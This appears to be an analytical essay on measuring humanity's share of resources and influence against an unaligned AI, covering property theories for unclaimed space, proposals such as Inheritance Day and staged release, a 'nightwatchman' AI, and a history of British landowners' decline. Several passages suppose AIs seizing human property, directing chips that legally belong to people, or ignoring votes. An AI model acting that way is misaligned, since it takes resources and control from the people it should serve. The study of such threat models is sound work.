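Most of the resources that humans and AIs may one day divide belong to nobody, so anyone who sets a baseline has to decide how to count them. Suppose humans hold 99 units, an unaligned AI holds 1, and 900 are unclaimed. Over the following centuries, each side takes 450 of the unclaimed units. Humans end up with 549 of the 1,000 units, or 54.9%, and the AI has 451. Whether humans have kept their share depends on how the baseline counted the 900 unclaimed units.

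| Baseline | Treatment of the 900 units | Human share at the start | Change by the end | Unclaimed units humans needed to keep their share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | left out, or divided 99 to 1 | 99% | down 44.1 points | 891 |
| Human heritage | already humanity's | 99.9% | down 45 points | 900 |
| Unowned | part of the total, but nobody's | 9.9% | up 45 points | 0 |
| Equal split | 450 for each side | 54.9% | none | 450 |

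Leaving out the 900 unclaimed units gives humans 99 of 100 units, and dividing them in proportion to existing holdings gives humans 990 of 1,000, so humans' share is 99% under both methods.

The baselines differ only in the fraction of the unclaimed resources that they assign to humans. If φ (phi) is that fraction and U is the unclaimed amount, then

baseline share = (99 + φU) / (100 + U)

Humans keep their share if they end up with at least a fraction φ of the unclaimed resources. In the example, the 100 units already claimed are a tenth of the total, but the real proportion is far smaller. The Sun alone gives off 20 trillion times as much power as civilisation uses. When U is that large, today's holdings hardly affect the baseline, which is almost exactly φ.

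The unowned baseline then becomes very easy to beat. If the unclaimed resources were 20 trillion times the claimed ones, humans could take a billionth of them, leave the rest to the AI, and still have about 20,000 times their original share.

The methods also register a loss at different times. Suppose the AI takes its 450 units first and humans take theirs a century later.

| Method | Human share at the start | After the AI takes 450 | After humans take 450 |
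|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 99% | 18% | 54.9% |
| Human heritage | 99.9% | 54.9% | 54.9% |
| Unowned | 9.9% | 9.9% | 54.9% |
| Equal split | 54.9% | 32.4% | 54.9% |

Under the unowned method, the measured human share would stay the same while the AI took half of everything unclaimed. The proportional method overstates the loss because, at the halfway point, it assumes humans will get only 18% of the remainder.

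The proportional baseline is right for testing Christiano's argument because it matches the argument's prediction. If 99 human groups and the AI each start with one unit and compete equally well, each can expect 9 of the 900 unclaimed units. The AI got 450, or 50 times as many, so the strategy-stealing assumption failed badly. This test requires only a forecast, but deciding whether the AI took something that rightfully belonged to people also requires a theory of *original acquisition*, which explains how anyone can come to own something unowned.

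### Labour and the right to take

The best-known theory is John Locke's, in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Locke argues that people own themselves and therefore their labour, so someone who mixes their labour with something unowned, by gathering acorns or farming a wild field, comes to own it. He adds a condition, now called the *Lockean proviso*, that "enough, and as good" must be left for others.

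Locke also says that the turf a man's servant cuts belongs to the man. If the owners of machines own whatever the machines gather, then people with 99% of the machines can expect to acquire about 99% of what is unclaimed. This is the best argument from labour for the proportional baseline. But under this argument, each party's share depends on the work it actually does, not on what it owned beforehand. If the AI did half the work of settling space, it might be entitled to its 450 units under Locke's theory, even though humans fell far short of the baseline.

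The proviso seems to allow this outcome too, because the AI left humans as many units as it took. But the humans who took the other 450 left nothing for anybody born later. Robert Nozick explains in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) how this problem also affects everyone who took something earlier. Whoever takes the last free plot violates the proviso by leaving nothing for the next person. Since nobody may take that plot, the person who took the one before it left others with none they were allowed to take, which also makes them worse off. The same reasoning eventually reaches the first person who took anything. If the reachable universe is finite, a strict proviso would therefore forbid anyone to own any of it.

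Nozick prefers a weaker condition, that people may take something as long as this leaves others no worse off than if it had stayed free for everyone to use. Nobody may take the only waterhole in a desert and charge whatever they like, but people may take most land because private farming makes food cheaper for everyone. Nozick also doubts that labour determines how much somebody comes to own. He asks whether an astronaut who clears a patch of ground on Mars would own the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe.

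Nozick's theory gives the best defence of the unowned baseline. Until somebody takes the 900 units, humans are free to use them but own only their 99. Suppose the AI takes 890 units and in return gives people medicines that they value more than free access to those units. Nozick's proviso permits this. If people take the last ten units, the human share also rises, from 9.9% to 10.9%.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen objects in *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995) that Nozick compares each outcome with only one alternative. Suppose two people live off unowned land. One of them takes all of it, hires the other, and pays him slightly more than he used to get from the land. Nozick would allow this, even though the second person might have done much better by taking the land himself. The same objection applies to the unowned baseline. If an AI claims space first, people could be better off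 than if space had remained unclaimed but far worse off than if they had claimed it themselves.

### Equal shares and common ownership

Hillel Steiner argues in *An Essay on Rights* (1994) that everyone has a right to an equal share of the value of natural resources. People who take more than their share owe the difference to those who take less. This is the natural defence of the equal split. But Steiner means equal shares for individuals, while the example gives humanity as a whole the same share as a single AI.

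Counting individuals can produce almost any baseline. With 8.2 billion people and one AI, humans would be due nearly all of the 900 units, and the baseline would be 99.9%. If the AI ran 8.2 billion copies of itself and each copy counted, the baseline would be 54.9%. With ten times as many copies, it would be 18.1%. Dividing the 900 units equally among Christiano's 100 groups gives 99%, the same as the proportional baseline.

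Governments have had the same problem with radio frequencies. Foresight Institute's *Space Development Property Rights Legal Considerations* describes how giving each country equal slots left small nations with large amounts of bandwidth, which they could sell, so a resident of a small country got a far larger share than a resident of a big one.

It is also unclear what makes two shares equal when the parties want different things. Suppose 100 of the 900 units are near the Earth and 800 are far away. People value each nearby unit eight times as much as a distant one, while the AI values them all equally. If people divide the units into two piles and the AI chooses first, people can guarantee themselves half of the value, as they see it, by putting the nearby units in one pile and the distant units in the other. The AI takes the larger pile, and people get the 100 nearby units, bringing their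 total to 199 of the 1,000 units. A count of units therefore puts their share at 19.9%, even though they received half the value of the 900 units by their own measure.

The human heritage baseline fits the view that natural resources belong to humanity as a whole. Mathias Risse defends a version of this view for the Earth in *On Global Justice* (2012), arguing that nobody created its resources and everyone needs them. He distinguishes joint ownership, which requires all owners to agree to every use, from common ownership, which lets each person use resources as long as others can still meet their basic needs.

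Joint ownership supports the baseline best, because every unit the AI took without permission would then be taken from people. Risse favours common ownership, which is a weaker basis for counting all 900 units as human, because the AI could take 450 without infringing anybody's claim if people could still meet their needs from the rest. His argument is also harder to apply to space, because nobody needs a distant galaxy to survive. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* nevertheless defends common ownership of space, for the benefit of all people and future generations. The Moon Agreement uses similar language for the solar system.

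### Would an AI have a claim?

Locke's argument starts from the premise that people own themselves, so an AI owned by a company could acquire nothing for itself. Its 450 units would belong to the company, just as the turf a servant cuts belongs to his master in Locke's example. If people owned the company, all 1,000 units would count as human under the title test.

But an AI might own itself on Locke's view. *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* defines a person as a thinking being that can consider itself as the same being at different times, which doesn't require a human body. Locke also argued that parents don't own the children they make, partly because they don't design the child's parts or know how they work. Engineers don't design the details of a trained neural network either, so by this reasoning they might not own the AI. This reasoning may be too broad, though, since a farmer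 owns the apple tree he plants even though he didn't design it.

Nozick connects rights with the ability to form a picture of one's whole life and act on it. An unaligned AI that plans for the distant future might well have this ability, and its planning also makes it a serious rival to humans. For Steiner, having a right means being able to enforce or waive it, so an AI that could negotiate and keep contracts could plausibly have rights. He would then have to decide whether each copy of the AI has a separate claim.

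Risse's theory is the least favourable to AI because it derives ownership from human needs. An AI needs electricity and chips to keep running, but those needs would support a claim only if its survival mattered morally in a similar way to human survival.

### Proposals to distribute space

Several writers have proposed rules for dividing space before anyone takes it. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann recommend a version of "Inheritance Day", which the engineer Eric Drexler proposed in 1986. On a chosen day, every living human would receive an equal share of all unclaimed resources in the universe. The shares would be permanent and transferable, and there would be no second distribution. People born later would depend on gifts, inheritance or trade.

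Peterson and colleagues want people to have capital to trade once machines have made their labour almost worthless. They think distributing unowned resources would meet less political opposition than taking property from its current owners. They also object to *homesteading*, which lets people acquire land by occupying and developing it. Claimants waste resources racing to get there first, as Wei Dai's two players do when they compete for a second galaxy.

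Inheritance Day would make humanity's ownership of the 900 units official. Humans would then have 999 units and the AI 1, and with nothing left unclaimed, all four methods would give a human share of 99.9%. A method that had counted the 900 units as nobody's would show the human share rising from 9.9% that day, while one that had counted them as humanity's would show no change.

Such a jump would not give anyone control of more matter or energy. In *On Owning Galaxies*, Simon Lermen rejects the idea that property rights will survive advanced AI, and if he is right, the new deeds would be worthless. Under the command test, a galaxy that no person can reach or defend would not count toward humanity's share just because somebody had issued a deed to it.

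To justify making the shares transferable, Peterson and colleagues cite the economist Ronald Coase's argument that if ownership is clear and trade is free, resources end up in efficient use no matter who owned them first. Efficiency does not protect humanity's share, because an outcome in which AIs own everything can also be efficient. Since most people have never managed capital, Peterson and colleagues would let them trade only part of their share immediately and release the rest gradually from a trust, to protect them from foolish early mistakes. This would also slow any fall in humanity's share. If people could trade a tenth of the 900 units at first and sold all of it to the AI for services, the human share would fall to 90.9% and no further until the next release.

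In *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) describe a scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) until 2040. Their organisation, the AI Futures Project, lists the accompanying space governance plan under "Speculative Analysis". Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the team kept the plan out of the main text because its auctions for galaxies might put off policymakers in Washington.

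The plan would give people claims to space that they could exchange for assets on Earth. Kokotajlo and colleagues also suggest releasing resources in stages, with 10% now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on. If people received the first tenth of the 900 units, they would have 189 units and the AI 1, with 810 still unclaimed. The human share would then be 18.9% by the unowned method, 59.4% with an equal split, 99.5% with a proportional split and 99.9% as human heritage. Staged release therefore leaves most of the difference between the methods' results.

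The stages could also last so long that resources move out of reach before they are released. If each release came ten times as late as the one before, the tenth would come after 10 billion years, when 80% of the galaxies reachable now would be out of range. Probes would have to get there much earlier and hold the resources until somebody decided who owned them.

The plan suggests a way to do this, which Forethought develops further. Every probe would carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman", an AI that would keep a decisive advantage over everyone else in the new colony. It would stop the colonists from seizing resources that belonged to others, and let new probes leave only if they carried a copy of it. People could then own a galaxy from far away, but they would depend on an AI they could not overpower. Under the command test, the galaxy would count as human only if the nightwatchman accepted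 their instructions. Forethought suggests the nightwatchman could change its rules after a vote, but warns that bad actors could rewrite the rules if they were easy to change. Forethought would probably oppose the idea without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman would enforce only a narrow set of rules.

### The case for waiting

Forethought suggests delaying the probes until people have thought carefully about the nightwatchman's rules, and perhaps until technology is close to its limits and the dangers are better understood. Otherwise, a mistake in the rules could last indefinitely. If everybody waited, only a tiny fraction of the reachable galaxies would be lost, but a party that left early might take most of the reachable galaxies.

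Nearby resources are a more urgent problem. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* warns that a country or company with a temporary lead in technology could use it to grab unowned resources in the solar system. Delaying a decision about who owns these resources would therefore require a rule against grabbing them in the meantime.

Forethought's *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* recommends that major new institutions expire unless governments renew them. Its example is Intelsat, an international satellite organisation that began under interim agreements. Negotiations for permanent agreements started after five years, and the permanent agreements came into force four years later. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

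Temporary allocations should be counted separately. Suppose the AI receives 450 units for 50 years, after which people can decide whether to renew its rights. If those units count entirely as the AI's, humans have 54.9% once they have taken the other 450. That figure would understate humanity's long-run influence, since people would decide who used the AI's units after the 50 years. But if the AI had become too powerful to remove by then, the time limit would make no difference.

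### Whether people can sell their claims

If people can sell their claims only to one another, sales don't change the human share. If they can sell to an AI, the effect depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose people have received all 900 units of space, and the AI trades its only unit on Earth for 90 of them. Humans then have 910 of the 1,000 units, so their share by quantity has fallen from 99.9% to 91%.

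The sale doesn't change humanity's share of wealth. At that price, 90 units of space are worth one unit on Earth, so all 900 are worth ten. Humans hold 109 of the 110 units of value, or 99.1%, both before and after the sale. If space later became as valuable per unit as property on Earth, their share of wealth would fall to 91% without any further trade.

One commenter on *AI 2040* doubted that most people would sell. Each person would own about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe, and the commenter thought there might not be enough money on Earth to persuade more than a small minority. But even a minority could sell a great deal. If everything on Earth is worth $500 trillion and the AI owns 1% of it, the AI could offer $6,100 each for a tenth of the 8.2 billion claims. That is more than five years' income for someone living on $3 a day. The AI would then own 90 times as many units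 as it started with.

Kokotajlo and colleagues consider making people wait before they can sell their claims. A government could go further and make the claims *inalienable*, so that their owners can never transfer them, just as people in most countries cannot legally sell a kidney. The human share of legal ownership would then stay at 99.9% permanently, even if AIs eventually decided how to use every unit. An AI could gain that control through a thousand-year lease, which would give it nearly everything that a sale would. A ban on sales protects people's control only if it also covers leases, loans secured on the claims, and contracts that let an AI manage them permanently.

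Inalienable claims would also have no market price. Anyone counting in money would have to leave them out, which brings the human share back to 99%, or use a price that no buyer could pay. People could not exchange these claims for chips, factories or a different part of space, so their influence would be less flexible than if they held equal claims that they could sell.

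## When the measures disagree

Imagine two futures in which people hold the following percentages of each unit.

| Measure | Future A | Future B |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth | 90% | 50% |
| Energy | 20% | 50% |
| Compute | 10% | 50% |
| Votes | 100% | 50% |
| Counterfactual control | 15% | 50% |

In future A, people own nearly everything and cast every vote, but AIs run most of the machines and decide most of what happens. In future B, people and AIs have equal shares of everything. (Counterfactual control does not normally add up to 100%, so these figures are Shapley values.)

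A simple average of the five figures is 47 for A and 50 for B. If wealth and votes count double, A's average rises to (180 + 20 + 10 + 200 + 15)/7, or about 61, while B's stays at 50. A much smaller change is enough to put A ahead, because wealth and votes each need to count for only slightly over a sixth more than each of the other measures.

### The argument that the measures converge

An economist might doubt that future A could last. People there have nine times as much wealth as AIs, so if chips gave more influence than houses of the same value, people would trade houses for chips until chips became so expensive that a dollar's worth gave no more influence than a dollar's worth of anything else. If people and AIs wanted the same things, people would end up with about 90% of the chips and energy, the same as their share of wealth. People might own fewer chips if their tastes differed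 from those of AIs, but this would not matter much because they could buy more whenever they liked.

This argument assumes that somebody enforces titles, everything is for sale, holders know what to buy, and prices reflect how useful things will be in the long run.

If nobody enforces legal ownership, shares of wealth stop matching shares of energy, compute and control, because an AI can take over a power station that still appears in its owner's accounts at full price. Something similar may well have happened in future A. If AIs owned 90% of the chips but only 10% of all wealth, and had no debts, the world's chips could be worth at most a ninth of all wealth. If chips are worth more than that, AIs must be directing many chips that legally belong to people.

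The second premise fails for votes wherever selling them is illegal. People can therefore keep all the votes while losing their share of everything else. If the law gave AIs votes, people could also lose most of the votes and stay rich. Trade restrictions can separate wealth from compute too. For example, American export controls have stopped Chinese companies from legally buying some of the most advanced AI chips at any price.

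If holders don't know what to buy, their wealth today doesn't reliably predict their later shares of energy, compute and wealth itself. Trammell and Patel point out that real estate, mostly their own homes, makes up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans. An ordinary house is almost useless for making computers, robots or energy. The price of a median American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana, which might eventually be a good site for solar panels or robot factories. If a family keeps its house and an AI buys the pasture, their wealth is equal now, but the AI may later have far more energy and money.

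A group's share of wealth differs from its share of energy and matter when prices don't reflect long-run usefulness. Suppose a claim to another star's output will be worth $1 trillion in 500 years, when somebody can first use that output. Investors who require a return of 5% a year would pay only about $25 for the claim today. A patient AI could buy thousands of such claims without noticeably changing anybody's share of wealth.

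Democracies don't let people buy and sell votes, so the argument could at best show that the measures based on wealth, energy and compute would converge. It also includes no estimate of how long this would take. In Britain, different measures of landowners' influence fell at very different times, even though the courts protected landowners' property throughout.

### British landowners from 1700 to 1914

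In 1700 land was Britain's main form of capital, and landowners dominated Parliament. *The Evolution of the British Aristocracy in the Twentieth Century* explains that the older aristocracy lived mainly on rent from farmland, with some income from minerals and urban property. The House of Lords had 371 peers in 1830 and could reject any bill.

Land made up 43% of Britain's national wealth in 1700, 52% in 1800, 37% in 1850 and 24% in 1870. At 1700 prices, its share fell to 33% by 1800 and 14% by 1870. The two sets of figures differ because the amount of land hardly grew, so its price rose as other kinds of capital multiplied. For much the same reason, the human share in the earlier example of services and machine goods could be both 60% and 1.5%.

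Britain's land was worth about £200 million in 1700 and £1.4 billion in 1870, in the money of each date. Its value rose almost sevenfold, while national wealth rose twelvefold. In 1873, about 7,000 people still owned over 80% of the United Kingdom's land, according to the historian Eric Evans. Measured by acreage, their position would have seemed commanding, but all of Britain's land was by then worth only about a quarter of national wealth.

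Landowners kept their political positions for longer. According to the history blogger richardjohnbr (2011), 16% of members of Parliament were landowners in 1885, compared with 38% from industry and commerce. Yet landowners made up almost half of the Cabinet ministers who served between 1886 and 1914. Counting votes would have missed this influence, because 7,000 landowners were well under 1% of the electorate.

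Incomes from farming began to fall in the late 1870s, when cheap foreign grain was arriving in large quantities. Some estates lost up to half their farm income within 15 or 20 years. But *Trajectories of Aristocratic Wealth, 1858–2018* (2022), which uses records of what hereditary peers left when they died, finds that their average wealth did not fall in this period, even relative to the rest of the economy. It dates the serious decline to the Second World War and after.

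These records have two weaknesses as a measure of landowners' wealth. The study leaves out property held in family settlements, which included much of the land, so its figures would not fully reflect a collapse in land prices. New peerages for businessmen, who were much richer than the older landed peers, also hid a decline between the wars. Similarly, humanity's measured share could rise if the definition of "human" expanded to include a rich new group.

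| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Land's share of national wealth | 52% in 1800 | 24% in 1870 |
| Sons of peers and baronets in the House of Commons | 217 in 1833 | 170 in 1880 |
| Landowners among Cabinet ministers | 27 of 49 in 1868–86 | 49 of 101 in 1886–1914 |
| Farm income on the worst-hit estates | full rents before 1878 | down by about half in the 1890s |
| Power of the House of Lords over most bills | could reject them until 1911 | could only delay them after 1911 |
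| Peers' average personal wealth | no fall in the late nineteenth century | serious fall from the Second World War |

The rows cover different but overlapping groups, since some landowners were not peers and not all peers lived off land. But the differences in timing are too large for definitions alone to explain. Someone studying peers' wills in 1890 would have found no sign of decline, even though land's share of national wealth had been falling for most of the century.

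An early loss on one measure may also have contributed to a later loss on another. The Lords rejected the government's budget in 1909, and two years later they lost their power to block most laws. The top rate of inheritance tax rose from 8% at the start of the century to 40% after the First World War and 80% by 1950. The world wars would probably have raised taxes even if the Lords had kept their veto. Other rich families' share of wealth shrank too. The richest 1% owned about 70% of Britain's wealth around 1900 and less than 20% in the early 1980s.

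Three of the convergence argument's premises failed in this case, although the state enforced titles. Family settlements prevented many heirs from selling their land freely until an 1882 law made sales easier. Many owners stayed in farming instead of buying shares in industry. Land prices in the 1870s did not reflect the coming decline, in which farmland lost almost two thirds of its inflation-adjusted value by the early twentieth century.

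### What the landowners' decline implies for people

Millidge argues from the history of landowners that owning capital will not keep people in charge. The Industrial Revolution needed enormous investments in factories, canals and railways, and landowners had the capital and political power to benefit from it. They still lost their dominance within 100 to 200 years.

Landowners had the same problem setting rents that Millidge expects people to have with AIs. They knew roughly what a field would produce and could charge a tenant farmer almost all of the surplus, but they could not judge what a factory on the same site would earn. Many landowners could also offer a site, but few people could run a factory, so industrialists kept much of the gain. Millidge expects people's political power on Earth to outlast their economic power, roughly as British landowners' did.

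However, landowners' living standards may not have fallen. Total land values rose a great deal before 1870, and landowners who lost farm income may have had other investments. In every decade from the 1850s to the 2010s, the median hereditary peer left more than £1 million in 2018 money. Millidge agrees that a moderately rich person with a country house today is probably better off than a powerful lord was several centuries ago.

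This is a good answer to the fear that people would become poor, but it does not show that they would keep their influence. Comfortable British landowners could not stop Parliament from abolishing the tariffs on foreign grain in 1846 or restricting the House of Lords in 1911. The British case is unusually favourable, because landowners in Russia and China lost their property in revolutions. If AIs seized human property, living standards might fall along with the human share.

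The comparison with landowners is weaker if AIs are aligned, because industrialists weren't created to serve landowners. If 90% of industrialists had worked to enrich landowners, and had been as capable as the rest, landowners could have kept about 90% of the new wealth without understanding factories. The landowners' decline is therefore better evidence about AIs that keep their earnings for their own purposes than about aligned ones.

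### Combining the measures into an index

A weighted index combines the five figures into one number that is easy to follow over time. A government could decide in advance to investigate if the index fell below 80, for example. Somebody has to choose the weights, though, and there is little evidence to guide the choice. Beckley could test his measure of national power against two centuries of wars and disputes, but nobody has a comparable record of societies that lost influence to AIs.

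Equal weights do not avoid the problem, because the result still depends on which measures are included. If national and local votes are counted separately, and people have 100% of both in future A and 50% of both in future B, A's average rises to 56, above B's. The result also depends on the total used to calculate each share. If the energy figures are shares of the Sun's whole output instead of the energy in use, they are almost zero in both futures, and A's average is 43 while B's is 40.

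An average also lets a high figure on one measure make up for a low one on another. A gets 20 of its 47 points from votes, but those votes may achieve very little if AIs can ignore the results. A *geometric mean*, which multiplies the five figures together and takes the fifth root, reduces this effect. It gives A about 31 and B 50. In 2010 the United Nations switched from an average to a geometric mean for its Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income. However, a geometric mean is zero if any one of the figures is zero. People who let AIs own all the chips would score zero, even if they could switch the AIs off at any time.

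### Ranking only when every measure agrees

Another response is to give no overall figure. One proposal in the economist Amartya Sen's *On Economic Inequality* (1973) is to call one distribution more equal than another only if all the chosen measures of inequality agree. The result is a *partial ordering*, which ranks some pairs and leaves others unranked.

This rule would not rank futures A and B if applied to humanity's share. It would rank B above a future in which people had 40% on every measure, without anyone having to decide how many votes are worth a chip. British landowners clearly had less influence in 1950 than in 1800, because they scored lower on every measure in the table.

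Under this rule, however, a single measure can block an obvious conclusion. If people had 51% of the votes and 1% of everything else, we could not rank that future below B, where they have 50% of everything. We could not even conclude that British landowners lost influence between 1880 and 1914, because peers' personal wealth had not fallen. Formal authority is especially likely to block a ranking, since people could keep all of it while losing their other influence. Adding measures makes this problem worse, because a new measure can only prevent rankings.

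Sen also explored a compromise in which people agree on a range of acceptable weights and accept a ranking if every set of weights in the range produces it. Suppose everyone agrees that wealth and votes together deserve at most a third of the total weight. A's index is then at most (1/3 × 100) + (2/3 × 20), or about 47, so B wins whatever the exact weights are. If everyone agrees that wealth and votes deserve more than half, A always wins. Between 37.5% and 50%, the winner depends on the exact weights. Equal weights give wealth and votes 40%, which is in this range.

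This compromise makes partial orderings much more useful, but people have to agree on the range of weights. Someone who thinks votes are worthless without control would give them almost no weight, while someone who expects AIs to obey the law might give them more weight than anything else. They disagree about how AIs will behave, so choosing a better formula cannot settle the disagreement.

### Choosing a measure by its purpose

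The third response is to ask what the measure is for. A tax authority preparing for full automation needs to know who owns capital, so it should look at wealth. Someone who wants to know whether people could still change course needs an estimate of counterfactual control, and would prefer B even though people are richer in A. The best unit for testing the strategy-stealing assumption might be chips while they are scarce and free energy in the distant future.

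This approach avoids adding things that have no common scale. It also explains how two people can rank A and B differently without either being wrong, if one is asking about future income and the other about control.

Choosing a measure to suit a purpose lets people choose the purpose that produces the answer they want. A company that wanted to reassure the public could report that people still owned 90% of everything and cast all the votes, while its critics could report that people controlled only 10% of the compute. Requiring forecasters to name their measure before they see the figures would help, as would publishing all five figures alongside the chosen one.

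Neither precaution helps to predict who will shape the long-run future, because the right measure for that depends on which resource will matter most. A British landowner in 1800 could reasonably have measured influence in acres, since land had been the basis of power for centuries. In 1873 a few thousand people still owned most of the land, but much of the country's new wealth was in railways, factories and foreign investments.
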